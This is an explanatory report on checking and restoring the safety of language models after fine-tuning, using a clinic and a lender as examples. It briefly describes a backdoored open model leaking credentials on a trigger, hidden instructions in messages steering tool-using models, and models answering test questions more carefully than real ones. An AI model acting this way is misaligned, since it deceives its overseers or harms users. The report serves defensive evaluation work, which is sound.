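A safety score applies to one saved model under one set of conditions. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share increased. The training data was deliberately harmful, so this doesn't show that training on a clinic's messages would cause hidden damage. But as with Scale AI's results for Lightning, a score with reasoning on doesn't apply to the same model with reasoning off.

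An overall average can also hide a change in one area. In an earlier run by Kaplan, the combined score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the model had shifted on self-interest and on accepting human control. Models may also recognise test questions and answer them more carefully than real ones. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected the results but could not rule it out.

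A large drop in a model's safety score on the same requests is good evidence that fine-tuning made the model less safe, if the drop recurs across training runs and people confirm it by reading the answers. A small drop on one test may be due to chance or to the judge reacting to the model's new style. A good score is harder to interpret than a bad one, because even three hundred refusals can't prove that a model will never tell a patient how much of a drug would be fatal, whereas one such answer, confirmed by a clinician, proves that it can.

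## What should a safety review after fine-tuning include?

A good review compares the adapted model with the starting model and also checks the adapted model against fixed limits. The comparison shows what fine-tuning changed, but not whether the starting model was good enough for the job. The nine steps below cover both checks.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Record what changed | Judgement |
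| 2. Set the depth of testing by the possible harm | Judgement |
| 3. Fix pass limits before testing | Judgement, and FDA practice for medical devices |
| 4. Run the same tests on both models, as people will use them | Strong evidence |
| 5. Test for eight kinds of failure | Good evidence for most, thin for long conversations and tools |
| 6. Test with filters on and off | Arithmetic and judgement |
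| 7. Have people read a sample of answers | Strong evidence |
| 8. Get sign-off from someone outside the training team | Judgement, and long practice in banks |
| 9. Keep a fallback, monitor use and name the triggers for a new review | Good evidence that retraining changes safety; judgement for the rest |

The experiments show that particular checks catch particular failures. An organisation that follows all nine steps seems likely to have fewer accidents, but the experiments don't show this.

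### Recording the change and choosing the depth

The engineer first records the exact starting model and where the copy came from, the training data, the method and settings, the random seed, and an identifier for the finished file. If the clinic plans to merge the LoRA weights or compress the model, the engineer does that before testing, because a score applies only to the weights that produced it. SafeTune, built by Seth and colleagues, similarly logs the settings of each training run and labels the resulting model with its measured drop in refusals.

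The record also gives the clinic something accurate to show an auditor. *The Fine-Tune That Erased the Alignment You Inherited* (2026), a commentator's blog post, describes teams that answer requests for safety documents with the developer's model card, which covers only the model before fine-tuning.

The review should also cover where the copy of the model came from. Markovic reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model that made it leak a project's credentials in response to a particular trigger.

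The organisation then decides how much to test. Scovetta advises companies to start from what they use the model for and what could go wrong in that use. That means asking how bad a mistake could be, whether a competent person checks each answer before it takes effect, whether the model can act through other software, and how many people a mistake could affect before anyone noticed.

A shop whose staff edit every product description needs only a light review, while a lender whose model recommends loan decisions needs a full one. The clinic falls in between, because nurses read every draft but a wrong dose could kill someone. The clinic shouldn't rely too heavily on the nurses, since people who approve several hundred drafts a day may start to skim.

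### Fixing the pass limits first

An engineer who has spent weeks on a model may find reasons to accept a disappointing score. Choosing the limits before the test makes that harder. The clinic might decide that its model must:

- refuse at least 90 percent of the harmful requests in each public test
- lose no more than five percentage points against the starting model
- decline no more than 5 percent of harmless requests that look harmful
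- never state a fatal dose or reveal a patient's details from the training data

These numbers are examples, and no research has established the right ones. Using them would still require an organisation to make some useful decisions early. In the SafeTune comparison, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 80.3 percent of harmful requests on average before any fine-tuning. A clinic with a 90 percent limit would probably have to reject it as a starting model or justify a lower limit in writing.

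A limit on failures also has to suit the size of the test. To allow one failure and still get the assurance that 300 requests without a failure would give, the clinic needs about 473 requests.

The limit on change should always apply to the total change from the original model. If the clinic retrains every three months and compares each version only with the previous one, each version could lose four points and still pass, leaving the model 16 points worse after a year.

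When there are many limits, a sound model will sometimes fail one by chance. With 20 independent limits, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The clinic should therefore also decide in advance how it will retest after a failure, using fresh requests. Otherwise, the team could dismiss any failure as bad luck. The last limit on the list needs no retest, because a single confirmed answer that states a fatal dose is reason enough to stop.

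### A loan model that was already failing

Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and their results show why comparing an adapted model with its starting model isn't enough. The table applies two invented limits to these results. One allows the adapted model to be up to ten points worse than the starting model, and the other sets a fixed standard.

| Measure | Before | After | Up to ten points worse | Fixed limit |
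|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests refused | 91.5% | 87.5% | Pass | At least 85%: pass |
| Fair-lending prompts refused | 8.3% | 0% | Pass | At least 90%: fail |
| Answers citing a protected trait | 66.7% | 95.8% | Fail | At most 1%: fail |

A lender that ran only the general test would have seen a drop of four points while its score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524, so the training would have looked like a success. Even with the fair-lending prompts, comparing results from before and after training reveals only one of the two problems, because refusals were already rare before training.

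The starting model also fails both fair-lending limits. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, the adapted model would have passed every comparison with the starting model while still citing a protected trait in two out of three answers. The lender would have needed a fixed limit to notice the problem.

Seth and colleagues don't state how many fair-lending prompts they used. Every fair-lending percentage they report fits a set of 24, and 48 or 72 would also work. If the number was 24, the results support three conclusions with very different strength:

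- Refusals fell from two to none. This is no real evidence of a change (p = 0.5 in an exact test on paired answers). Even with 48 prompts it would be inconclusive, though with 72 it would be fairly clear.
- Answers citing a protected trait rose from 16 to 23. This is reasonable evidence that the model got worse, with p between 0.02 and 0.04 depending on which answers changed. It still comes from a single training run.
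- The starting model refused only two prompts. The 95 percent confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from 1 to 27 percent, so even the most favourable figure would be far too low.

The most certain result is therefore that the starting model failed. The prompts deliberately pushed it towards unlawful decisions, so it would probably do better on ordinary applications. Still, about two dozen well-chosen prompts were enough to expose a model that failed most of the time, though too few to measure a small change.

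Counting refusals is also the less useful of the two fair-lending measures. If a loan officer asks the model to consider an applicant's religion, a good answer might decline to do so but still assess the application on income and debts. A lender should mainly count how often a protected trait affects the decision.

### Testing both models as people will use them

The clinic should give the original and fine-tuned models the same requests, system prompt, retrieved leaflets and answer settings. It can then attribute a difference to fine-tuning more confidently, and the results will apply to the product that nurses use. The clinic can't use the developer's published score as the "before" result, because the developer probably used a different prompt and judge model.

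Settings that seem unrelated to safety can greatly affect it. Scale AI tested whether Nemotron 3.5 Lightning would point out that a request lacked a necessary fact. The model did so 86 percent of the time with reasoning on and 37 percent with reasoning off. If a clinic tested the model with reasoning on and then turned reasoning off to save money, the model might guess a patient's weight instead of asking for it.

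The engineer also has to test the saved copy that the clinic will launch. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the copy from the final pass through the data usually scored best on the task, so most organisations are likely to choose it.

### Eight kinds of failure

| Test | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | A patient asks how to forge a prescription |
| Over-refusal | A patient asks how to kill head lice |
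| Rules of the field | A parent asks for a dose above the clinic's limit |
| Long conversations | A patient asks for the same dose again after several friendly messages |
| Every language served | The same requests in Polish |
| Leaks of training data | A user asks about a named former patient |
| Bias | Two identical messages carry different names |
| Tool use | A message contains a hidden instruction to change an appointment |

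The clinic can use free public tests to check how the model responds to general harmful requests. The main SafeTune suite combines seven of these tests, each with between 200 and 1,290 requests. The clinic should keep the seven scores separate, because *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* found that safety can improve on some tests and worsen on others, which an average can hide.

The review should also score over-refusal separately from safety. Seth and colleagues test it with 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming, and keep the result out of the safety average. XSTest is a smaller public option, with 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones that resemble them.

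Public tests barely cover the rules of a particular field. *FinHarmBench* (Choi, Yang and colleagues) found that models specialised in finance can be less robust than general models against harmful financial requests. Domyn (2026), an AI vendor, argues that general benchmarks largely overlook harmful requests that sound like routine professional work, such as asking for market-manipulation strategies as "research". Domyn has a commercial interest in this claim, but the loan case supports it.

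An organisation usually has to write these tests itself. The clinic could ask its clinicians for the worst mistakes a new colleague might make and turn each into several requests. Each harmful request should be paired with a harmless one that is as similar as possible, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything or answering everything. Scale AI's profiling test used such pairs and also included legitimate tasks that look like profiling, such as ranking candidates by exam score.

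To test for bias, Scale AI also gave the model files that differed only in a name, a stated trait or a school. If the decision changes, the model is using that detail, even if its explanation never mentions it. A lender could run this test on its own past applications. It would complement the count of protected traits in the loan case, which can detect discrimination only when it appears in what the model writes.

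There is less evidence on long conversations. *The Fine-Tune That Erased the Alignment You Inherited* cites a review by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, which found that models adapted to a field can drift in long, task-specific exchanges that single-question tests don't cover. This account is second-hand, and Seth and colleagues did not test long attacks. But patients do send follow-up messages, so the clinic has good reason to include some exchanges of ten or more messages. A staff member can play the patient, or another model can if a person checks the transcripts.

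The language tests have firmer support, since *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that results depend on the test language. A fluent speaker should check the translated requests, because the model may refuse a clumsy translation or answer it harmlessly only because it misunderstood the request.

The engineer can check for leaks by searching the model's answers for names, phone numbers and long word-for-word passages from the training file. The search should also cover answers to unrelated questions, since Choudhari and Singh found customers' details in such answers. The engineer can also add a few records of invented patients to the data before training and later try to make the model reveal them. If it does, it may reveal real patients' records too.

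The review should include tool tests if the model can do more than write text. The main danger is an instruction hidden in a message or document, which the model may follow as if it came from its owner. Before safety training, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt ignored only 47 percent of the planted instructions that Scale AI had designed to make it waste tokens. Wasted tokens cost money, but a similar instruction to cancel appointments could hurt patients. The clinic should run these tests on a copy of its booking system and check what the model did there, because the model can write a polite answer and still take the wrong action.

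### Filters on and off

The clinic needs to test with the filter off to measure the model itself, and with it on to measure what patients and nurses will see. Both results matter because a filter can hide a large loss of safety. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of unsafe answers, and fine-tuning raises the model's failure rate from 5 to 20 percent. With the filter on, the rate rises from 0.5 to 2 percent. In a test of 300 requests, that means about six unsafe answers instead of one or two, a difference the clinic could easily put down to chance. If the supplier later switched to a weaker filter, more of the unsafe answers would reach patients.

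Testing only with the filter off would be misleading too, because it would exaggerate the danger of the finished product and miss any harmless messages the filter blocks. For example, a clinic's filter might block every message that mentions self-harm, including those from patients who need a prompt reply.

For single questions, the engineer can save the model's unfiltered answers and then run the filter on the requests and answers, so the second result takes little extra computing. Long conversations need separate runs because a blocked answer changes what the patient writes next.

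The clinic should also use different programs as filter and judge. If Llama Guard, for example, does both jobs, it will usually label an answer safe when it has already let that answer through as the filter. The failure rate will then look close to zero even if the answers are harmful.

### Reading a sample by hand

A person would quickly spot mistakes like those Vishnubhotla and colleagues found, where the judge model labelled one-word answers unsafe. Reading the test requests also helps. When the same researchers used GPT-4o to sort requests by how harmful the user's intention was, they checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with only 78 percent.

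The clinic's readers should see answers from both models in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They should read some answers that the judge passed and some that it flagged, because flagged answers alone can reveal false alarms but not dangers the judge missed. At least one reader needs to know the field, because a confident answer with the wrong dose looks fine to an engineer.

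Two people should independently judge some of the same answers. If they often disagree, the clinic's definition of an unsafe answer is too vague, and the clinic should fix it before anyone relies on the score.

### Who signs off

The person who approves the model should not have trained it. No experiment on adapted models shows that this leads to better decisions, but the engineer who trained the model has an obvious interest in it passing and may overlook the same problems that the test misses. Banks have long asked for independent validation for similar reasons.

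In a small clinic, a senior nurse or a doctor could approve the model. They need to see the limits, the results and the worst answers in full, and must have the authority to refuse, but they don't need to understand LoRA. The approval should name the exact model file, the system prompt and the permitted use, so that nobody can later apply it to another version.

The approver should also know who will pay if the model causes harm. Cooley advises organisations to consider this when the model's provider offers no contractual protection, so it makes sense for the clinic to check its insurance policy before launch.

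### Fallbacks and triggers for a new review

The clinic should keep a complete earlier version that it can restore quickly, including the weights, system prompt, filter and settings. SafeTune packages models in this way and releases a new version only after that version meets the safety thresholds. The fallback must also have passed its own review. In the loan case, the starting model cited protected traits in two-thirds of its answers, so the lender's safe fallback would be to have staff assess applications without the model.

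After launch, the clinic needs a way to notice failures that the tests missed. Nurses already correct bad drafts, so the software can prompt them to mark the dangerous ones. Someone should also read a random sample of drafts each month, including those that nurses sent unchanged. A sudden drop in corrections could mean that the model has improved or that the nurses have stopped reading carefully.

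The clinic should list in advance the events that require another review:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New training, merging or compression | All the tests, compared with the original starting model |
| New prompt, documents, tool, filter or reasoning setting | Tests the change could affect, plus a short set of harmful requests |
| New language or group of users | Tests for that language or group |
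| New purpose | The whole review, including the depth and limits |
| Serious failure in use | Restore the fallback, add the failure to the tests, then review |
| A year without any of these | A short set of tests and a check of the record |

The first row has the strongest evidence, since even a new random seed can change the safety score. Seth and colleagues also list the effect of repeated rounds of fine-tuning on repaired models as an open question. The yearly check is a matter of judgement. Staff may have started using the model for jobs that nobody reviewed, even though the weights don't change by themselves.

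### A light version for small organisations

A full review may be too much for an organisation with ten employees. A lender might spend 50 hours writing 300 pairs of fair-lending requests, 20 hours reading answers, 15 on long conversations and 30 on everything else, or about three working weeks in total. These are rough estimates, but most of the expense is clearly people's time.

Computing costs much less. SafeTune's full suite, including the over-refusal test, has 5,335 requests, so testing two models produces 10,670 answers. At 300 tokens an answer and a slow 40 tokens a second, one data-centre chip would take about 22 hours to generate them. Scale AI paid about $186 for 27 chip-hours of training, or roughly $7 an hour. At that rate, the answers would cost about $150. Running several requests at once would cut the time considerably.

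For low-risk uses, a light version of the review can keep the most valuable parts. The shop would give both models SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests, XSTest's 250 harmless ones and 60 requests from its own work, for a total of 1,500 answers. Generating and judging them would take about three and a half hours on one chip and cost roughly $25.

| Task | First review | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
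| Record the change | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Choose the pass limits | 1 hour | None |
| Write or update 60 requests | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Set up and run the tests | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Read 150 answers | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Have a second person decide | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| **Total staff time** | **12.5 hours** | **5 hours** |

The estimates assume that someone on the team can already run the model, which is reasonable if the team has just trained it. Ready-made tools such as NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench could reduce set-up time.

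This version would catch the large drops in refusals that researchers often find after training on harmless data. It is much weaker at testing the shop's own rules, because a model that passes all 60 requests could still have a failure rate of up to about 5 percent. It also leaves out long conversations, tool use and hidden instructions. These limits are acceptable for product descriptions that an employee edits, but not for a chatbot that talks to customers unsupervised or can issue refunds.

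A small organisation with a high-risk use still needs the full review, because an unfair loan refusal does the same damage to an applicant however small the lender is. A lender that can't afford the full review can use the model for safer work instead of loan decisions, such as drafting appointment letters that staff check.

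## Can lost safeguards be restored, or replaced by filters around the model?

Organisations can often restore most of the refusals that a model lost in fine-tuning, sometimes within seconds. Repairs work less well on faults specific to a field, such as biased lending, and they can make a model refuse too often. A filter around the model catches some of the remaining problems but misses other kinds.

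Lost safeguards can be restored because fine-tuning seems to leave much of the safety training in place. Cao and colleagues found that adapted models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the weights rather than erasing it.

| When it acts | Method | What the organisation needs |
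|---|---|---|
| Before training | Choosing or adding examples | Spare data or a set of safety examples |
| During training | Gradient projection | Control of the training software, safety examples |
| After training | Adding a safety vector | The weights, and a safer version of the starting model |
| After training | Further safety training | The weights, safety examples, more computing time |
| In use | Steering | Access to the model's activations |

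A customer of a fine-tuning service usually controls only the data. The clinic holds the weights of its model, so it could use any of these.

### Choosing and mixing the training data

The simplest precaution is to add harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the training file. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B by adding 100 of these safety examples to 1,000 training examples. When 5 percent of the training data was harmful, the safety examples cut the share of unsafe answers from 34.9 to 3.1 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on the task. When 25 percent was harmful, they cut it only from 53.8 to 37.5 percent. The clinic's messages are harmless, so the 5 percent result is more relevant to it, though it might need far more than 100 safety examples to balance 15,000 messages.

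An organisation with more data than it needs can instead leave out the examples likely to do damage. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for this. The clinic would supply its full pool of messages, a small set of excellent replies as the target, and a reference set of requests on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The reference set could be harmful requests that the starting model refuses.

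The method first works out the best small change to the weights, Δ, by solving

maximise −gᵀΔ, subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ

Here g is the slope of the loss on the target replies, so −gᵀΔ is the expected improvement at the task. The matrix F measures how strongly each change to the weights would alter the answers to the reference requests, and ρ is the amount of alteration the clinic will accept. A second limit keeps Δ small. When both limits matter, the solution is proportional to

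−(F + αI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix and α is a constant that depends on the limits. Suppose that changing either of two weights would help the task equally, but the first strongly affects refusals (F = 9) and the second does not affect them at all (F = 0). With α = 1, the first weight moves in proportion to 1/10 and the second in proportion to 1. The software then picks training examples, one at a time, whose combined effect comes closest to this ideal change.

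For a small enough change, the budget ρ limits the average rise in the probability of a bad answer to a reference request to at most about √(ρ/2), so a budget of 0.005 allows a rise of up to about five percentage points. But this guarantee covers the ideal change, not a whole training run on real examples, and Jung and colleagues choose ρ by trial. In tests that included programming and medical questions, they report that their method caused less unwanted drift than other selection methods and achieved competitive results on the task.

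The method preserves whatever the starting model does on the reference requests, including its mistakes. If a lender's starting model already cites religion or sex to justify decisions on those requests, the method would preserve that fault too.

Better training settings may also prevent some of the loss without special data. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) lowered the share of unsafe answers by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully. They argue that poor settings often cause the damage people attribute to fine-tuning itself.

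### Constraining the training

Gradient projection, the method in *SafeGrad*, checks each training step for conflict with safety. The software calculates the direction that would most improve the model at the customer's task, g_task, and the direction that would most improve it on a set of safety examples, g_safe. If the two point in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

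For a model with two weights, let g_task = (3, −4) and g_safe = (0, 2). Their dot product is −8, and the negative sign means they conflict. The formula gives g′ = (3, 0), which keeps the part of g_task that doesn't affect safety. The software then adds g_safe, usually at full strength, which moves the weights in the direction (3, 2).

With 20 percent harmful training data, the full method reduced unsafe answers from 54.1 to 4.4 percent and lowered task accuracy by about one point. It also used nearly four times as much computing, measured by memory and time. Part of the improvement came from how it used the safety examples, of which twenty were enough. The model has to match the starting model's probabilities for every possible next word, which gives it much more information than a single written refusal.

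On harmless data, however, the projection may have little effect. Yi and colleagues measured the conflict as the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is negative when the directions oppose each other. The cosine was −0.16 for entirely harmful data and 0.02 for harmless data. Any protection for the clinic would therefore come mainly from the safety examples, not the projection.

Another approach prevents fine-tuning from changing how the model responds to harmful requests. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third matrix, P, to LoRA, so that the correction to each layer becomes BAP instead of BA. They choose P so that it turns the activations from a sample of harmful requests into zeros, which means the correction has no effect on those requests. They also freeze the parts of the weights that respond most to harmful requests. After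 training on maths problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent under AsFT, the best earlier method they tested. Its maths accuracy was also two points higher than under AsFT. The protection is exact only for requests like those in the sample, so the clinic would have to include its own dangerous questions in it.

### Adding a safety vector

An organisation that has already trained its model can edit the weights directly. The method, called task arithmetic, needs a version of the starting model that somebody has given extra safety training. Subtracting the starting weights from the safer weights gives a safety vector, which the organisation adds to its adapted model:

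θ_repaired = θ_adapted + α(θ_safer − θ_start)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.53 in the safer version and 0.48 after the clinic's training. With α = 0.2, the repaired weight is 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.486. The software does this for every weight the edit covers, in seconds and without further training.

The strength α matters a lot. Seth and colleagues used SafeTune to repair the small Llama model they had trained on medical consultations. The table includes SafeMerge, which changes each layer's weights according to how far that layer has moved from the safety-related directions.

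| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After medical training | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Safety vector, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

Both repairs recovered about half of the lost HarmBench refusals. In a separate run at full strength, the safety vector cut refusals to 13.5 percent and the exam score to 20.7 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. A clinic that applied the standard formula without trying several strengths could have made its model less safe and useless.

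### Further safety training

Guo and colleagues found that about ten refusal examples could undo the damage from 100 harmless examples. *Safety at One Shot*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that a few training passes on a single example fully restored safety, whatever the model's size. These results are encouraging for ordinary refusals, but one example can hardly teach a model a hospital's dosing rules.

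In work published on 1 December 2026, Scale AI used much more extensive safety training on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. It trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in stages. The first stage used dangerous, borderline and harmless requests paired with suitable answers. It lowered the model's risk score, measured with reasoning on, from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages, including preference training, lowered the score to 15.3 but added about 22 refusals among 500 harmless requests. A company that cared more about helpfulness could have stopped after the first stage.

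After the company trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt with reinforcement learning, the model declined 59 percent of improper profiling requests, up from 8 percent. It declined 54 percent in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas absent from the training data. Among other side effects, it refused slightly more requests on one test of harmless requests. The computing for the training cost about $186, which excludes the cost of writing and checking the requests.

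Scale AI sells this kind of work, and it chose which risks to report and wrote the profiling test itself. Even its improved model still complied with about four in ten profiling requests. The company also trained models as NVIDIA had released them, not models damaged by a customer's data. The results show that safety training can be cheap and effective, but if the clinic fine-tuned an improved model on its messages, the model could lose some of the improvement.

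### Steering at run time

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is answering. In its simplest form, the software adds a fixed vector v to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + cv

The vector can be the refusal direction, and the constant c sets how much of it is added. Suppose a model refuses when a request scores at least 0.8 along this direction. After fine-tuning, a request for help with a robbery scores only 0.5, so the model complies. Adding 0.4 raises the score to 0.9, and the model refuses again. An ordinary question about opening hours moves from 0 to 0.4, and the model still answers it. But a patient's alarming but legitimate question about an overdose might also start at 0.5, and the model would now refuse that too.

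Some versions reduce this problem by adding the vector only when a separate check finds signs of harm. Steering is easy to reverse, but the protection disappears if someone copies the weights to another system without the steering software.

### SafeTune's comparison of repairs

Seth and colleagues compared three kinds of repair on four of their adapted models. The table shows the average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests. Unlearning here means training the finished model not to give a set of harmful answers, while also training it on a set of answers to keep.

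| Model and training data | Starting model | After fine-tuning | Safety vector | Gradient projection | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The worst case, the small Llama trained on code, rose from 13.6 percent to between 68 and 99 percent. Gradient projection had an easier task than the other two methods because it started again from the undamaged model and repeated the fine-tuning with protection, while the others had to repair the damaged model.

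Nine of the 12 repaired models refused more often than their starting models. Some of them may be safer, but a model that refused everything would also score well on these tests, and a refusal rate of 99.1 percent is uncomfortably close to that. SafeTune's over-refusal test could show whether the models also refuse harmless requests, but the published comparison doesn't give its results, so readers can't tell whether the unlearned model would still answer a harmless question such as how to kill a frozen process.

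The large Llama with gradient projection scored 8.9 points higher on maths and 10.1 points higher on law than the version fine-tuned without protection, but another repair method, SCRUB, reduced maths accuracy to zero. These exam scores don't measure over-refusal, because exam questions rarely sound dangerous.

Choosing a defence by its refusal rate can also lead to the wrong choice. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared three defences after training on partly harmful data. The defence whose answers OpenAI's moderation tool rated safest refused only 20 percent of harmful requests. Another refused 50 percent, but its answers were rated slightly less safe.

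Each figure in the SafeTune comparison comes from a single run with one random seed. Chance could explain the gap between 93.6 and 82.8 percent on legal data, since Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point difference between seeds, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 13.6 to 68 percent. The table also shows only the best result for each kind of repair. Several other defences that act during training barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, including AsFT, the strongest competing method in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' tests. A good result in the paper that introduces a method is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on the clinic's model.

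### The credit-risk model after repair

General repairs can leave some problems in place, as the loan model shows. Seth and colleagues first edited its weights and then added steering. Strong steering in the later layers made the model much less useful, so they used weaker steering in the early layers.

| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Fair-lending prompts refused | Answers citing a protected trait | Decision quality |
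|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After weight repair | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| With steering added | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

On the general test, the repaired model looked safer than the model the lender started with, and it made better decisions by the researchers' measure. But it still cited a protected trait in five out of six answers, more often than the starting model did. If the test had 24 prompts, the two repairs together reduced the number of such answers from 23 to 20.

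The safety vector came from training on general conversations about helpfulness and harm, which probably contain little about lending law. Bolt improved much more on profiling after training on profiling requests. A lender would probably need to write its own fair-lending examples, train the model on them, and test it on different prompts.

### Why two papers disagree about Vaccine

Seth and colleagues attribute some of their best results to a defence they label "SafeGrad/Vaccine". But *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found that more harmful requests succeeded with Vaccine than after ordinary fine-tuning. The share rose from 14 to 99 percent with harmless medical data, and from 81 to 94 percent in finance.

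The two papers probably tested different methods. SafeGrad and Vaccine come from separate papers and work differently, and SafeTune's own catalogue lists them as different techniques. The text credits the 93.6 percent refusal rate on legal data to "SafeGrad/Vaccine", but the results table lists it under SafeGrad alone. The good results are therefore most likely evidence for SafeGrad's gradient projection.

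Vaccine also belongs to an earlier stage of a model's life. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, designed it for developers to use during safety training, before any customer's data arrives. At each step, the software finds the small disturbance to the activations that would most damage the model's safe answers:

ε = ρ∇L / ‖∇L‖

Here L is the loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, ∇L is its slope with respect to the activations, and ρ sets the size of the disturbance, ε. The software adds ε to the activations and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway, so that later fine-tuning should disturb the model less.

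The workshop paper describes Vaccine as following the slope of the task loss on harmless data. In that setting, L measures how well the model reproduces a medical answer, so the training helps the model keep its medical answers under disturbance, and nothing in the formula protects refusals. This explains why Vaccine failed to help. It doesn't fully explain a rise to 99 percent, because there is no obvious reason why a disturbance chosen to spoil medical answers would make harmful ones more likely. The paper argues that the disturbance does push the model towards harmful behaviour, but the paper also introduces a rival method, which scored 4 percent on the same medical test.

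The original tests are also consistent with the workshop result. Huang and colleagues reduced the harmful score by up to 9.8 points in models fine-tuned on partly harmful data. Harmless data alone did little damage in their experiments, so they had little reason to study it.

Later results for Vaccine are modest, even against partly harmful data. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports an average harmful score on Qwen2.5-7B of 68.95 without any defence and 62.8 with Vaccine. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the original Vaccine paper, found this family of defences fragile.

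A clinic that chose Vaccine because of the results labelled "SafeGrad/Vaccine" could end up with a less safe model than if it had used no defence. SafeTune's example code runs Vaccine on the customer's own training data, which is close to the setting where the workshop paper found Vaccine harmful.

### Can filters do the job alone?

If a filter blocked every dangerous answer, it would hardly matter whether the model behind it still refused anything. Fine-tuning the main model leaves a separate filter unchanged, one filter can protect several models, and an organisation can replace the filter without retraining anything. For some products, a very simple filter is enough. If the clinic's model only sorts messages into three levels of urgency, a program that rejects every other output makes it almost impossible for the model to explain how to build a weapon, though the model could still label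 an emergency as routine.

Filters are best at recognising text that is openly violent, sexual or hateful. They are much weaker when harm depends on facts outside the text. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be correct for one drug and fatal for another. A loan refusal can be discriminatory without mentioning religion or sex, and a polite message can confirm a payment to the wrong account. To catch these cases, a filter would need the relevant rules as well as the drug's name, the applicant's file or the payment record.

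The same programs often serve as both filters and judges, so a bank's filter may share the judges' weakness in regulated fields such as finance. This undermines the usual argument for two layers. A filter that catches 90 percent of unsafe answers cuts a 20 percent failure rate to 2 percent, but one that catches only half of them in finance cuts it to 10 percent.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose the clinic receives 9,000 messages a month, nine of them harmful. If its filter catches 90 percent of harmful messages and blocks 5 percent of harmless ones, it would stop about eight harmful messages and 450 harmless ones. Staff would soon loosen the filter or switch it off. A model that can distinguish questions that only sound dangerous from those that are reduces the need for such a strict filter.

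Some organisations have no filter unless they install one. Scale AI gives the example of a defence analyst using an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst may ask for a summary of reports on a chemical plant accident, then ask how to cause one, and no provider's filter would check either request. The analyst's agency could run a filter on its own network, but somebody would have to choose, test and maintain it.

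Organisations may want to fine-tune the filter as well, to suit their own vocabulary. In a 2026 symposium paper, *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues trained three filter models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca and then sent them 20 harmful requests. Granite Guardian refused 17 before training and none afterwards, when all its answers were ambiguous, neither refusing nor helping. Its activations for harmful and harmless requests also became indistinguishable, which is worse than the damage fine-tuning usually does to a chat model. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one.

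The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the activations that separate harmful from harmless requests. Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20, but Llama Guard only went from refusing three to refusing five.

Twenty requests are enough to show a drop from 17 to zero, but not to measure smaller changes. The scoring also suits filters poorly, because it looked for refusal keywords, but filters normally label requests safe or unsafe. WildGuard "refused" only seven requests even before training. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to follow general instructions, which few organisations would want from a filter. Training on patient messages correctly labelled safe or unsafe might do much less damage.

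Hossain and colleagues show that a filter can lose its safety behaviour in the same way as the model it protects. If the clinic fine-tuned both on harmless messages, the two could fail together. The clinic would be safer leaving the filter as released and adding separate rules for its own terms. If it does retrain the filter, it should test the new version on labelled harmful and harmless messages before relying on it.
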